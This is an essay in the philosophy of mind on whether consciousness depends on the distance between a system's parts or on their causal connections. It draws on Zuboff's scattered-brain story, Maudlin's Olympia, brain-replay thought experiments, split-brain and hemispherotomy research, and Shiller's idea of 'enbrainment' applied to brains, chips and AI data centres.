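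This objection makes sense when the surgeon cuts fibres, because each cut stops some signals and could prevent a neuron from firing. It doesn't work when the surgeon brings scattered parts together without changing the signals, because the same neurons fire wherever the parts are. Anyone who thinks a mind suddenly appears as the parts get closer has to find a sudden physical change other than neurons firing, such as a change in the shape of a field, or accept that a mind can appear without any sudden physical change.

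## Whether distance or causal connection matters

A recording could give each half of the woman's brain the right impulses, but only the radio links let each half cause the other's impulses. Replacing the links with recordings, as the scientists in Zuboff's story do, makes the system differ from an ordinary brain much more than distance does.

### From recordings to single firings

The scientists reject wires and radio as too slow and turn to Bert's idea of a device that plays a prepared program of impulses into each hemisphere. They already know which pattern they want, so they can work out in advance what each hemisphere would have received from the other. The impulses are never late because they don't have to travel between the hemispheres, which can now sit in laboratories on opposite sides of town.

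Cassander objects that his colleagues no longer require causal connection or nearness. They reply, as before, that the source of the impulses makes no difference to the neurons. They then argue that if neither hemisphere affects the other, there seems to be no reason to run them at the same time, so one laboratory could supply its half of an experience on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath, and billions of people each look after one neuron and a device that fires it on schedule. The neurons are no longer in their original arrangement. People again fire them in the right order at the right times, but only because they assume this matters. Two men, both called Spoilar, then work out what the beliefs behind the project imply.

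One Spoilar reasons as follows:

1. People replace worn-out neurons with others of the same type, and nobody thinks this spoils the experience.
2. So when a neighbour's bath breaks, Spoilar's neuron can do the job of the broken one, which was the same type.
3. He can fire it where it is, since position doesn't matter.
4. By firing repeatedly, one neuron could do the job of every neuron of its type.
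5. A neuron can't tell how many times it has fired, or in what order, so a single firing could do for all of them.
6. One firing by one neuron of each type is therefore enough for every possible experience, and neurons in ordinary heads already provide that.

The other Spoilar's argument works even if the neurons must fire at particular times. After saboteurs kill many of the neurons, he notices that the operator beside each bath has a brain full of working ones. Suppose an experience requires a neuron of type A to fire, then one of type B a millisecond later, then one of type C. Perhaps millions of neurons of each type are firing in the operators' brains at any moment, so some will fire at exactly those times for unrelated reasons. If the neurons don't have to affect one another, the experience has already occurred and the baths are unnecessary.

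Both men conclude that the theory undermines itself. The scientists believe in brains because of experiences such as looking at brains in laboratories. But if stray firings are enough for every possible experience, the scientists could have had those experiences in almost any world, including one without anything like the brains they seemed to see. One Spoilar says the theory can't survive unless it is "tempered with Cassanderish principles".

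### Which condition prevents the collapse

Restoring only the requirement that the neurons be close together would not save the theory. As the second Spoilar points out, all the firings he needs already occur inside a single operator's head, where the neurons are close together. To exclude those firings by position, we would have to require the neurons to be arranged as they were in the original brain, which is a much stronger condition than nearness.

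Zuboff's story doesn't refute the view that experience depends on a pattern of neural firing if the pattern must include causal connections. The neurons in the operators' heads happen to fire at the right times, but the A neuron doesn't make the B neuron fire, so under this requirement their firing doesn't produce the experience. Neurons that are miles apart but linked by radio still meet the requirement. The story is therefore a strong argument against the claim that replaying the firings is enough for experience, but not against the claim that a conscious system's parts can be far apart.

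Maudlin (1989) makes a similar point in a footnote about Zuboff in *Computation and Consciousness*. He says that someone who thinks consciousness depends on computation can deny that the programmed neurons are conscious. This is because a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances, while the recordings fire each neuron whatever the others do.

Maudlin takes a different view of distance. He imagines a computer that carries out one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, with its parts widely scattered. He finds it very odd to suppose that this machine could be conscious, but he can't see how to turn the oddness into an objection, because the computation is the same. (The machine's parts are together whenever it is working, so it isn't a scattered system in the sense of the separation argument.)

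The scientists in Zuboff's story like to ask whether part of a brain could know the difference. The story also shows why this question has less force as the parts get smaller. A hemisphere can register a great deal, but a single neuron registers almost nothing about the rest of the brain.

### Replaying a brain and taking it apart

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turn Zuboff's story into an imaginary laboratory experiment. They start with the hypothesis that neurons cause consciousness by firing. A volunteer sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every impulse in her brain. The experiment then has four stages:

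1. Electrodes make each neuron repeat its recorded activity and override all its other inputs. The volunteer's finger presses the button again, because the neurons that control it fire too.
2. Researchers use light-sensitive receptors to block every synapse in her brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but the electrodes keep them firing as before.
3. Surgeons cut the visual cortex, which handles sight, free from the rest of the brain but leave it in place.
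4. They lift it out, and the replay continues in both pieces.

After each stage, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the volunteer still experiences green. The neurons fire identically throughout, so anyone who accepts the hypothesis must answer yes each time. The surgeons could keep dividing the brain until its neurons were completely scattered, so the hypothesis implies that completely scattered neurons can be conscious.

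Gidon and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks consciousness survives the cut but not the removal of the visual cortex makes distance vital to consciousness. The synapses are already blocked and every neuron is still firing on schedule, so the main change is that the visual cortex is further away. They ask whether a brain's size would then affect its consciousness, since a larger brain's regions are further apart.

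This is a good test of distance for someone who thinks a replayed brain is conscious. But someone who thinks the volunteer stops seeing green as soon as the replay starts will say no at every stage, whatever she thinks about distance.

SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports an informal Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro about a similar series, in which the person was waving to herself in a mirror:

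| Stage | Respondents who thought the experience would occur |
| --- | --- |
| Replay in an intact brain | 70% |
| Replay with every synapse blocked | 28% |
| Replay with the neurons in laboratories around the world | 24% |
| The same, with the firings in the wrong order | 11% |

In a Twitter poll, the share of people answering yes fell 42 percentage points when the synapses were blocked, and only four more when the neurons were sent around the world. This suggests that lost connections bother people more than distance does, but Twitter polls are weak evidence, and many people who would have objected to distance may have already said no.

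SelfAwarePatterns also doubts that the person would have an experience with the synapses blocked, because the brain is thought to store memories by changing the strength of synapses, and the person would remember nothing afterwards. But some sedatives leave patients awake and talking with no memory of it later, and few people would conclude that those patients felt nothing.

Gidon and colleagues challenge anyone who says no at the first stage to explain why a brain is different from a heart. If researchers replayed the recorded activity of every muscle cell in a heart, it would pump blood, even though the cells no longer triggered one another. One possible answer is that some activities consist partly of responding to something. If someone plays recordings of the two sides of an old phone call in two empty rooms, every word comes out on time, but nobody is having a conversation. It is unclear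 whether experience is more like pumping blood or having a conversation.

They think replay could help decide this and suggest that visual implants for blind people might provide clues. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes to a patient's visual cortex could eventually make her sight worse, because the electrodes would leave too few neurons free to interact. But if the electrodes reproduced normal activity exactly, she would say she could see well whether or not she could.

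### What theories of consciousness imply

Gidon and colleagues use the experiment to compare theories of consciousness. One of them is Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex. These are their conclusions about four kinds of theory:

| Theory | Replay | Synapses blocked | Visual cortex removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global workspace | Consciousness not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
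| Recurrent processing | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Field theories | Conscious | Conscious | Experience may change or end |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

The results for the global workspace and recurrent processing depend on treating these as theories about which neurons fire and when. Defenders of global workspace theories could object that the theories require information to be widely available, and that no process in the brain can use this information during a replay because the electrodes override every input. Defenders of recurrent processing could object that feedback is one area's influence on another, which a replay removes.

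Gidon and colleagues ask whether there is any reason to add a causal requirement to these theories, apart from wanting to avoid the conclusion that scattered brains are conscious. Zuboff's story provides one. Without such a requirement, stray firings of neurons in ordinary heads would be enough for any experience, which would undermine the evidence for the theories themselves.

Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's electromagnetic field could hold that distance matters rather than causal connection. Cutting the visual cortex free but leaving it in place would presumably change the field very little, while lifting it out would change the field a great deal.

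### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing integrated information theory since 2004. Bartlett (2022), in *Does integrated information theory make testable predictions*, explains that under this theory, the more states a system can be in, the greater its capacity for consciousness, but it is conscious only if its parts affect one another. Roughly, the theory identifies a conscious state with the state of whichever set of parts has the densest causal connections. The amount of integrated information is called Φ (phi).

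For example, suppose that every second, two lamps, A and B, each copy the state the other was in a second earlier. If A is on now and B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. The lamps could have been in any of four states a second ago, and their present state rules out all but one. That gives two bits of information, since each bit halves the number of possibilities.

Now consider each lamp separately and treat the other's influence as random. Lamp A is on, but this reveals nothing about whether A was on a second ago, because A copies B. So each lamp by itself has zero bits of information about its own past, and the two bits exist only because the lamps affect each other. (The calculation follows an early version of the theory. The current version uses a more complicated measure.)

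Suppose a recording now controls both lamps and puts them through the same states. A is on and B is off, as before, but the recording would have put them in this state whatever they had been doing a second ago. Their present state rules out none of the four possible earlier states, so the two bits become zero. For the same reason, Gidon and colleagues conclude that on this theory the volunteer loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins, before anyone blocks a synapse.

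The distance between the lamps doesn't appear in this calculation. If they were ten kilometres apart and copied each other by radio, there would still be two bits. But the theory is about physical parts, including the radio devices, so the design of the links might matter. One device for each neuron could give a different result from a single computer that handled every impulse, even if both delivered the same impulses on time. The design would matter just as much if the halves of the brain were in one room.

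The theory also implies that a silent neuron can contribute to experience. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Inactive versus inactivated elements*, calculate that a small system still generates 1.2 bits when none of its parts is firing, compared with 4 bits when one of them is. But if they disable a silent part and replace its signals with noise, the structure that represents the system's experience collapses.

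On this view, Bartlett writes, disabling the neurons that respond to red could change a person's experience of a blue screen, even though those neurons are silent while she looks at it. A brain in which no neuron was firing could also be conscious, as long as every neuron was ready to respond.

Bartlett argues that nobody can test these predictions. If disabling the silent neurons changes nothing else in the person's brain, she has no way to report a difference. If she does report one, some other activity must have changed, and that change could explain her report. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) describes an international project that aims to find out whether silent neurons contribute to consciousness, using methods such as behavioural tests and brain imaging. If Bartlett is right, the researchers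 will find it hard to separate the effect of silent neurons from the effects of any other activity that changes at the same time.

### Connections that nobody uses

It is strange to suppose that a connection could affect an experience without carrying any signal during it. Maudlin uses this to argue against computational theories of consciousness. He starts with a computer called Klara, which stores 1s as full water troughs and 0s as empty ones. Suppose, as a computational theory allows, that Klara has a toothache when it runs a certain program on certain data.

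Maudlin puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. He then builds a mechanical arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the same troughs she does. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running her program.

Next he places a copy of Klara beside each trough, with a wooden block jamming its gears and a chain connecting the block to a float in the trough. If the trough contains something unexpected, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, now gives the right response to any data, so it is running the program. But with the toothache data, every trough contains what it should, so the floats stay still, the copies of Klara stay jammed, and only the arm operates.

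According to the computational theory, the toothache occurs when the idle copies are connected but not when they are missing, even though the same physical events take place in both cases. Maudlin makes this harder to accept by letting the chains rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. At that point Olympia can no longer run the program, so the toothache should stop, although nothing ever pulls the chains. The threshold view of distance has a similar difficulty.

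A computationalist can reply that idle parts carry information. A silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no smoke, but only if its battery works. Maudlin agrees that a slack chain carries information when it is sound but not when it is rusty. He objects that a toothache happens at a particular time, so it should depend on what is happening then. He finds it more plausible that intelligence depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, since intelligence is a capacity.

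Computationalists also have a good reason to care about unused connections. If a system only had to pass through the right sequence of states to implement a program, we could match a rock's changing states to almost any program's steps. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* calls arguments like this "exploding implementation" arguments. They resemble the second Spoilar's discovery that firings in the operators' heads match any experience. Computationalists exclude the rock by requiring that the system would also have responded correctly to other inputs, but the same requirement makes Olympia's idle machinery matter.

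*Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the computations a machine actually performs. One could say that Olympia's idle copies belong to the algorithm and that experience depends only on the actual computations. Connecting the copies then wouldn't have to affect the toothache, but a defender of this view has to explain why the arm isn't performing those computations by itself.

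Maudlin prefers a functionalism based on which parts help cause what happens. On this view, Olympia's idle copies make no difference, because they don't cause anything. A replayed brain has lost something important, because electrodes cause every firing. Stray firings in the operators' heads also lack the right causes. This avoids both Zuboff's collapse and the puzzle about rusty chains. But it can be hard to say which parts play a causal role. For example, a neuron may fire partly because another neuron that could have inhibited it stayed silent.

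### A device that does nothing

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a kind of replay that can leave all the causes in place. They simulated an artificial brain with two inputs and five neurons. Green light turns on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire. Other colours turn on at most one input, and one input makes only one neuron fire.

They recorded the brain's response to a green light and replayed it with a voltage clamp, which constantly measures a neuron's voltage and adds current only when the voltage departs from the recording. When they showed the brain a red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing current, and all five neurons fired as they would have for green. When they showed it a green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp added no current and the neurons went on making one another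 fire.

Yet with the clamp on, the simulated brain could no longer respond differently to red. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because, when the light is green, it removes only what would have happened with other lights. If experience depends on the whole computation, switching on the clamp can change the experience of green or end it, even though the clamp does nothing to the neurons.

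They compare the clamp to a device in a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man called Jones decides to do something wrong. Unknown to him, a device in his brain would have made him do it if he had changed his mind. Jones doesn't change his mind, so the device never acts, and Frankfurt holds him responsible. If Jones's responsibility depends on what actually happened in his brain, perhaps his experience does too.

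A computational functionalist could answer that the neurons might keep their ability to respond to red even though the clamp prevents them from using it. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Gidon and colleagues reject this answer. They treat the clamp as part of the system, since different inputs no longer lead to different states while it is on. The comparison also doesn't help with Maudlin's rusty chains, because rust changes the machine itself.

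The case in which the clamp adds no current is easier to arrange in a simulation than in a living brain. Molecules in a brain move randomly, so a second response to the same green light would never match the first exactly, and the clamp would have to keep making small corrections. A digital computer can repeat itself exactly, so the argument is strongest for computers.

Gidon and colleagues say the clamp does not formally challenge integrated information theory. In that theory, consciousness depends on what a system could do, so switching on the clamp should reduce it. They still find it counterintuitive that a device could reduce consciousness without doing anything.

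### Scattered parts that still interact

The halves of the woman's brain have both kinds of causal connection these arguments distinguish. Impulses in one half actually cause impulses in the other, and if the left half had fired differently, the right half would have responded. So we can leave open whether unused connections matter. If an ordinary brain has the causal connections that consciousness needs, a scattered brain with a full set of working links has them too.

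The theories in the table therefore give little support to the idea that distance matters. If a theory allows that scattered neurons can be conscious during a replay, it should also allow this when radio links connect them, because the linked neurons fire in the same way and also affect one another. Integrated information theory rules out consciousness in the replay, but it does not treat distance itself as a barrier. Only the field theories in the table give a reason to treat removing the visual cortex differently from disconnecting it and leaving it in place.

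The surgeons could still damage the woman's causal connections by fitting fewer radio links to save money. Suppose they know that only a tenth of the connections between the halves will carry an impulse while she smells the rose, and they fit links only to those. Her neurons fire as they would have with the full set, and every impulse that crosses town has its normal cause. But if someone gave her an onion to smell instead, some of the necessary impulses could not cross.

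According to integrated information theory, or any theory that requires her brain to be running the whole program, the missing links could change how the rose smells to her. On Maudlin's preferred view, they make no difference until she needs them. On either view, moving the halves closer together would not replace the missing links.

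## What existing brains and computers show about spread and connection

To test directly whether distance matters, researchers would need to move the parts of a conscious system apart while every signal still arrived on time, then compare it with a system that had the same cuts and links but whose parts stayed together. The best-known studies of divided brains don't provide this test, because surgeons cut the connections, so the patients lost signals, but left the parts where they were. Studies of brain waves compare long distances with short ones, but only within a single head.

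Even in the ideal experiment, the woman's reports couldn't show whether distance affects consciousness, because every hypothesis about distance predicts the same reports. But the experiment could show that the radio links were incomplete. If her neurons started to fire differently as the halves of her brain moved apart, even though every impulse arrived on time, the halves must have been affecting each other in some way that the links didn't carry.

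### Split-brain patients

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Surgeons began cutting it in the late 1930s to stop epileptic seizures from spreading across the brain. In the early operations they also cut several smaller connections, but in later ones they cut only the corpus callosum (Bayne, 2008, *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*).

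The operation has little effect on everyday life. Split-brain patients can drive and hold down jobs, and early researchers couldn't find anything wrong with them. The effects appear when an experimenter sends different information to each hemisphere. What a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to her right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right goes to her left.

In one test, the experimenter shows the word "key-ring" so that "key" falls on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient typically says that she saw only "ring", because her left hemisphere controls speech. Yet her left hand, which her right hemisphere controls, may pick a picture of a key over pictures of a ring and a key-ring. Similarly, she can't name an object she feels with her left hand, or respond to it with her right hand.

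The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) notes that unified consciousness lets us compare things, such as the colour of a car outside and the colour of an icon on a screen. Split-brain patients, who have lost connections between their hemispheres, have trouble combining two halves of a word when each half is shown to a different hemisphere. Their hemispheres are still side by side, so closeness isn't enough to join the visual information in each. Closeness could still be necessary, but testing that would require moving the hemispheres apart while keeping their connections.

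The patients also pose a problem for theories that a shared electromagnetic field unites experience. The areas that first process sight lie mostly on the inner faces of the hemispheres, so parts of the left and right areas are only millimetres apart, and their fields should still overlap after the operation. But the patient gives no sign of having seen "key-ring". McFadden could reply that cutting the fibres changes how the neurons fire and so changes the field. He could also say that the field unites the two words but is too weak to affect her speech or hand movements, which would mean she has an experience she never reports.

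### One subject or two?

Bayne rejects the view, held by some early researchers, that only the left hemisphere was conscious after the operation because it produces speech. Some patients can speak with either hemisphere, and a rule that only speakers are conscious would exclude babies and people who have lost their speech after a stroke. When Roger Sperry and others tested the right hemisphere, it identified items about as well as the left, and its emotional reactions were similar in quality.

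If both hemispheres support experiences, the next issue is whether those experiences belong together. One argument that they don't goes as follows:

1. The patient has an experience of "key" and an experience of "ring".
2. She doesn't have an experience of "key" and "ring" together.
3. If two experiences belong to a single unified experience, the person experiences both contents together.
4. So the patient's two experiences don't belong to a single unified experience.

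One could deny the second premise by saying that she experiences both words together but can't use the combined experience. There is some precedent in George Sperling's experiments, where people who glimpsed a display of letters could name only some of them but said they had seen more. Split-brain patients, however, don't report having had such a combined experience, which makes the suggestion less convincing in their case.

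The patient's behaviour also suggests that the two experiences are separate, because "ring" can guide her speech but not her left hand, while "key" can guide her left hand but not her speech. However, information can reach one kind of response and not another in people with undivided brains. In one experiment, people had to press a key as fast as possible if they saw a certain letter, which was hard to see because another image followed it. They often responded correctly and immediately apologised for making a mistake, but nobody concludes that each of them had two minds. Bayne still thinks that a split in behaviour is a fairly good guide to a split in experience.

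Both arguments support the view that the patient has two streams of consciousness, and some philosophers would add that there are therefore two subjects. She may instead have a single stream that is only partly unified. For example, she might experience a mood together with each word without experiencing the two words together.

Bayne prefers a "switch model", in which consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres. The patient then has only one unified experience at a time, so she never has separate experiences of "key" and "ring" at the same time. This would avoid both arguments, because they assume that the two experiences happen at once.

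Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists unity among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, but argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can show which of them are. If he is right, we can't reject any of these readings on the grounds that consciousness is unified by definition.

Distance plays no role in any of the readings. They differ on what happens when the fibres stop carrying signals. In the woman's divided brain, radio links carry the signals those fibres would have carried, so she would read "key-ring" and choose the correct picture with either hand. If the engineers switched off the links that replaced her corpus callosum, she would behave like a split-brain patient, even if the two halves of her brain were next to each other on a table.

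### A hemisphere cut off from everything

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave that hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. They do this for children with severe epilepsy that other treatments can't control. The other hemisphere keeps the child conscious and can still control the body.

Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), ask whether the disconnected hemisphere might also be conscious. If so, it would be an "island of awareness", a stream of consciousness that the senses can't affect and that can't be expressed in movement. They admit that the isolation may be incomplete, since a few connections deep in the brain might survive the surgery.

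Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* describes a 2024 preprint in which researchers used fMRI, which tracks blood flow, to scan 26 people who had undergone the operation up to 19 years earlier. The isolated hemisphere still showed activity in each of the seven main networks found in a healthy brain, and the networks kept their normal hierarchy. This doesn't show that the hemisphere is conscious, because these networks largely survive in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

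In a study published in October 2025, researchers recorded brain waves from ten children before and after surgery that isolated one hemisphere, with an average of 20 months between recordings. After surgery, slow waves typical of deep sleep dominated the isolated hemispheres. Marcello Massimini, the study's senior author, warns that slow waves don't prove unconsciousness, since they also occur during some psychedelic trips and in conscious people with Angelman syndrome, a rare condition. His co-author Anil Seth thinks the most sensible interpretation is that consciousness in the isolated hemisphere is absent or diminished.

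If that is right, a hemisphere can lie next to a fully conscious one without being fully conscious itself. The isolated hemisphere has lost its input, including signals from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control sleep and waking. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing input and perhaps restore some form of consciousness.

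Whether a stimulator could replace the thalamus depends on what the thalamus does. It might only trigger the right activity in the hemisphere, in which case a stimulator might do the same. Or activity in the thalamus might itself be part of what consciousness consists of. A stimulator would then leave something out, but surgeons could still try connecting the hemisphere to a living thalamus by radio. Neither possibility gives a reason to think that the thalamus has to be nearby.

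Bayne and colleagues also describe experiments on small slabs of cortex disconnected from the rest of the brain. A slab measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produced a burst of activity only once every 10 to 33 seconds, while one measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second. The larger slab had ten times the area, and therefore many more neurons and loops of connections, so the difference does not show that neural activity needs room to spread out. To test the effect of spread alone, researchers would have to space out the small slab's neurons over the larger area with their connections intact.

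### Information shared across the scalp

Patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show no signs of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show some signs, though not reliably. King, Sitt and colleagues (2013), in *Information Sharing in the Brain Indexes Consciousness in Noncommunicative Patients*, looked for a difference between the two groups' EEGs. *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state*, a review of such studies, reports that the vegetative group had 75 patients and the minimally conscious group had 68. The 181 recordings also included some from conscious people.

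King and colleagues measured how much information the signals at two places on the scalp shared. The method, which they call weighted symbolic mutual information, works roughly like this:

1. Take a few successive readings from one electrode, such as three readings a few milliseconds apart, and record only their order of size. Three different readings can come in six orders, such as low-middle-high or high-low-middle, so each set of readings becomes one of six symbols.
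2. Do the same at another electrode.
3. Count how often each pair of symbols occurs at the same time, and compare this with how often it would occur by chance.

Apart from a scaling factor, the amount of shared information is the sum, over all pairs of symbols *x* and *y*, of

w(x, y) × p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where *p* is a probability and *w* is a weight of 0 or 1. Suppose all six symbols are equally common at both electrodes. If the two signals are unrelated, each pair has a probability of 1/36, which is exactly what chance predicts, so the sum is zero. If each symbol at one electrode always occurs with a particular different symbol at the other, six pairs have a probability of 1/6 each, and the sum is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

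The weight deals with a problem in all scalp recordings. The electric field from one patch of brain can reach two electrodes at once, so they may seem to share information when both are picking up the same source. *Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states*, which uses a similar measure, explains that pairs of identical or exactly opposite symbols get a weight of zero because a single source could produce them.

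The vegetative group had significantly less shared information than the minimally conscious group. The Institut du Cerveau reports that the amount rose with the patients' state of consciousness and treats this as support for global workspace theory. *Entropy and the Brain*, an overview of similar measures, says the difference was clearest over medium and long distances. Lamme states the result more boldly, saying that there is consciousness wherever neurons share information across 10 centimetres or more.

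The measure matched diagnoses that doctors had made mainly from the patients' behaviour, and such diagnoses are sometimes wrong. Bayne and colleagues note that about 15 per cent of patients in a vegetative state can change their brain activity when asked to, which suggests that they are conscious.

The finding is about communication over long distances, so it doesn't support the idea that the parts of a conscious brain must be close together. Lamme's summary also can't be a general law that the parts must be far apart, because a cat's brain is only about five centimetres long and could never meet the 10-centimetre standard. A more plausible explanation is that distant regions of a human brain tend to do different jobs. Sharing information across 10 centimetres then shows that, for example, areas that handle sight are communicating with areas that handle planning. In a cat, those areas are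 closer together.

Sharing information is also not enough to make two things parts of one mind. If two strangers hundreds of kilometres apart listen to the same radio programme, some of their brain activity will follow the same sounds, so their EEGs will share some information. The measure doesn't distinguish this from one region affecting another, and it would give the same result for a brain during a replay.

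Suppose researchers put electrodes on both halves of the woman's brain and moved the halves ten kilometres apart. The amount of shared information should stay about the same, because the measure depends on the pattern and timing of the signals, which the radio links preserve. By this test, she would look just as conscious as before.

### From distance to degrees

On Lamme's theory, the feedback behind conscious experience covers some distance in the brain and takes time. For example, a neuron in the visual cortex needs information from about 20 millimetres away to register whether its patch of an image belongs to an object or to the background. Lamme considers an argument that consciousness must come in degrees. Distance and time are continuous, so if consciousness depends on how far and how long the feedback extends, it seems consciousness should increase gradually too.

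Lamme says there might still be a sharp transition between unconscious and conscious processing, because feedback can make a small change in a cause produce a very large change in its effect.

A microphone and a loudspeaker show how this can happen. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, an amplifier boosts it, and the loudspeaker plays it again. Suppose the strength of the sound reaching the microphone is inversely proportional to the distance between the two, and that at exactly one metre the sound comes back equally strong each round. At 101 centimetres, each round is about one per cent weaker than the last, so the sound dies away, falling to about a twenty-thousandth of its original strength after 1,000 rounds. At 99 centimetres, each round is about one per cent stronger, so the sound builds into a howl. After 1,000 rounds it would be over 20,000 times as strong if the amplifier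 had no limit.

After any fixed number of rounds, the volume still changes smoothly with distance, although the curve is very steep. Feedback of this kind is therefore not enough by itself to set an exact boundary for consciousness.

Distance matters in this example because sound gets weaker as it travels. If an engineer turned up the amplifier to compensate, she could move the microphone ten metres away and the loop would behave as before, apart from the extra delay. The surgeons do the same for the woman's brain and also correct the timing, so the feedback between the halves has the same strength and rhythm at ten kilometres as at the start. Even if consciousness depends on feedback, then, Lamme's argument gives no reason to expect it to fade as the halves move apart, and the possibility of a sharp transition gives no reason to expect it to stop suddenly.

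### Parts that keep their jobs

Someone who finds a scattered brain hard to accept might suspect that it lacks some kind of physical integrity. The philosopher Derek Shiller has tried to say what integrity a conscious system would need. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, describe three conditions that he places on the realisers of a functional organisation:

- *Low material complexity.* The parts and states in the organisation must correspond fairly directly to physical things. A company fails this condition, because its financial health depends on ownership and complicated legal rules.
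- *Causal integration.* Each part must do its job through its own causal powers. A bomb explodes because of the chemicals inside it, whereas a book affects the world only through its readers.
- *Continuity.* Each part must have a lasting identity of its own, apart from its role. One man was the commander in chief of the United States throughout its part in the First World War, but different soldiers made up the vanguard at different times.

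Unger's scattered neurons seem to meet all three conditions. Each firing happens in one particular cell. That cell responds to its inputs because of its own chemistry, and it remains the same cell in the same container from day to day.

When an ordinary computer chip runs a simulation of the same brain, the voltage of each simulated neuron is a number in the computer's memory, and the computer may move that number many times while the program runs. The circuit that adds up one neuron's inputs does the same for the next neuron a moment later. To find a simulated neuron in the hardware, an engineer would have to follow a chain of memory addresses, and the answer would soon be out of date. So the chip fails Shiller's conditions, although all its parts are within a centimetre or so of one another.

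Whether the scattered neurons pass could depend on how their radio links work. Shiller imagines an enormous brain that fires in apparently arbitrary patterns, together with spreadsheets of rules that reinterpret each neuron's state so that the patterns match the workings of a human brain. The rules have no effect on the neurons, and he thinks such a system wouldn't be conscious. A radio device that relays an impulse is different, because the receiving neuron responds to the one that fired. If a central computer had to look up what each impulse was supposed to mean, the neurons would do less of the computation themselves, whatever the distance between them.

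Dung and Kersten don't accept the three conditions. If the conditions apply to all computation, they imply that an ordinary laptop doesn't compute. If they apply only to consciousness, someone who believes the right computation is enough for consciousness has no good reason to add them. If this objection succeeds, the chip may be conscious. The objection doesn't count against the scattered neurons being conscious, because they meet the conditions anyway.

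In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) introduces a related measure. A system is "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. Those pieces must keep the same jobs over time, not do many very different jobs, and work for only one system. A chip designed purely for mining Bitcoin scores well on this measure because each step of the calculation has its own circuit. The equipment behind a public random-number service always does the same job, but for thousands of unrelated users, so it isn't dedicated to any one system.

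Human brains are fairly enbrained, though neuroscientists disagree about how specialised their parts are. Shiller points out that a circuit can be dedicated to one function even if it spans several brain areas. Large AI models usually run on general-purpose processors in data centres, and different processors may produce different parts of a single answer.

| System | Are its parts close together? | Do its parts keep the same jobs? |
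| --- | --- | --- |
| A normal brain | Yes | Mostly |
| An ordinary chip simulating a brain | Yes | No |
| Neurons in separate containers, linked by radio | No | Mostly |
| An AI model running across a data centre | No | No |

Shiller also discusses a rule about location that Chalmers suggested but didn't fully endorse. It requires only that each component of a computation have its own physical region, which was the easiest way Chalmers could see to keep rocks and walls from counting as computers. Neurons in 86 billion separate containers would satisfy this rule.

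A limit on distance itself rarely appears in this literature. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify 14 objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. The list includes physical time, causal structure and electromagnetic fields, but has no separate entry for distance. They ask whether Block's story about the nation of China might show only that a computation's "spacing and timing" have limits, but they don't suggest what the limit on spacing would be.

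Shiller imagines a program that borrows unused brain circuits from sleeping volunteers in many places and coordinates them to run a single algorithm. He finds it hard to say whether this would create a mind distributed among the sleepers, or whether the sleepers would have experiences as they contributed. He thinks enbrainment is central to the case, because the circuits already belong to other minds and work for the new system only while their owners are asleep. The circuits would be borrowed in the same way if all the volunteers slept in one dormitory.
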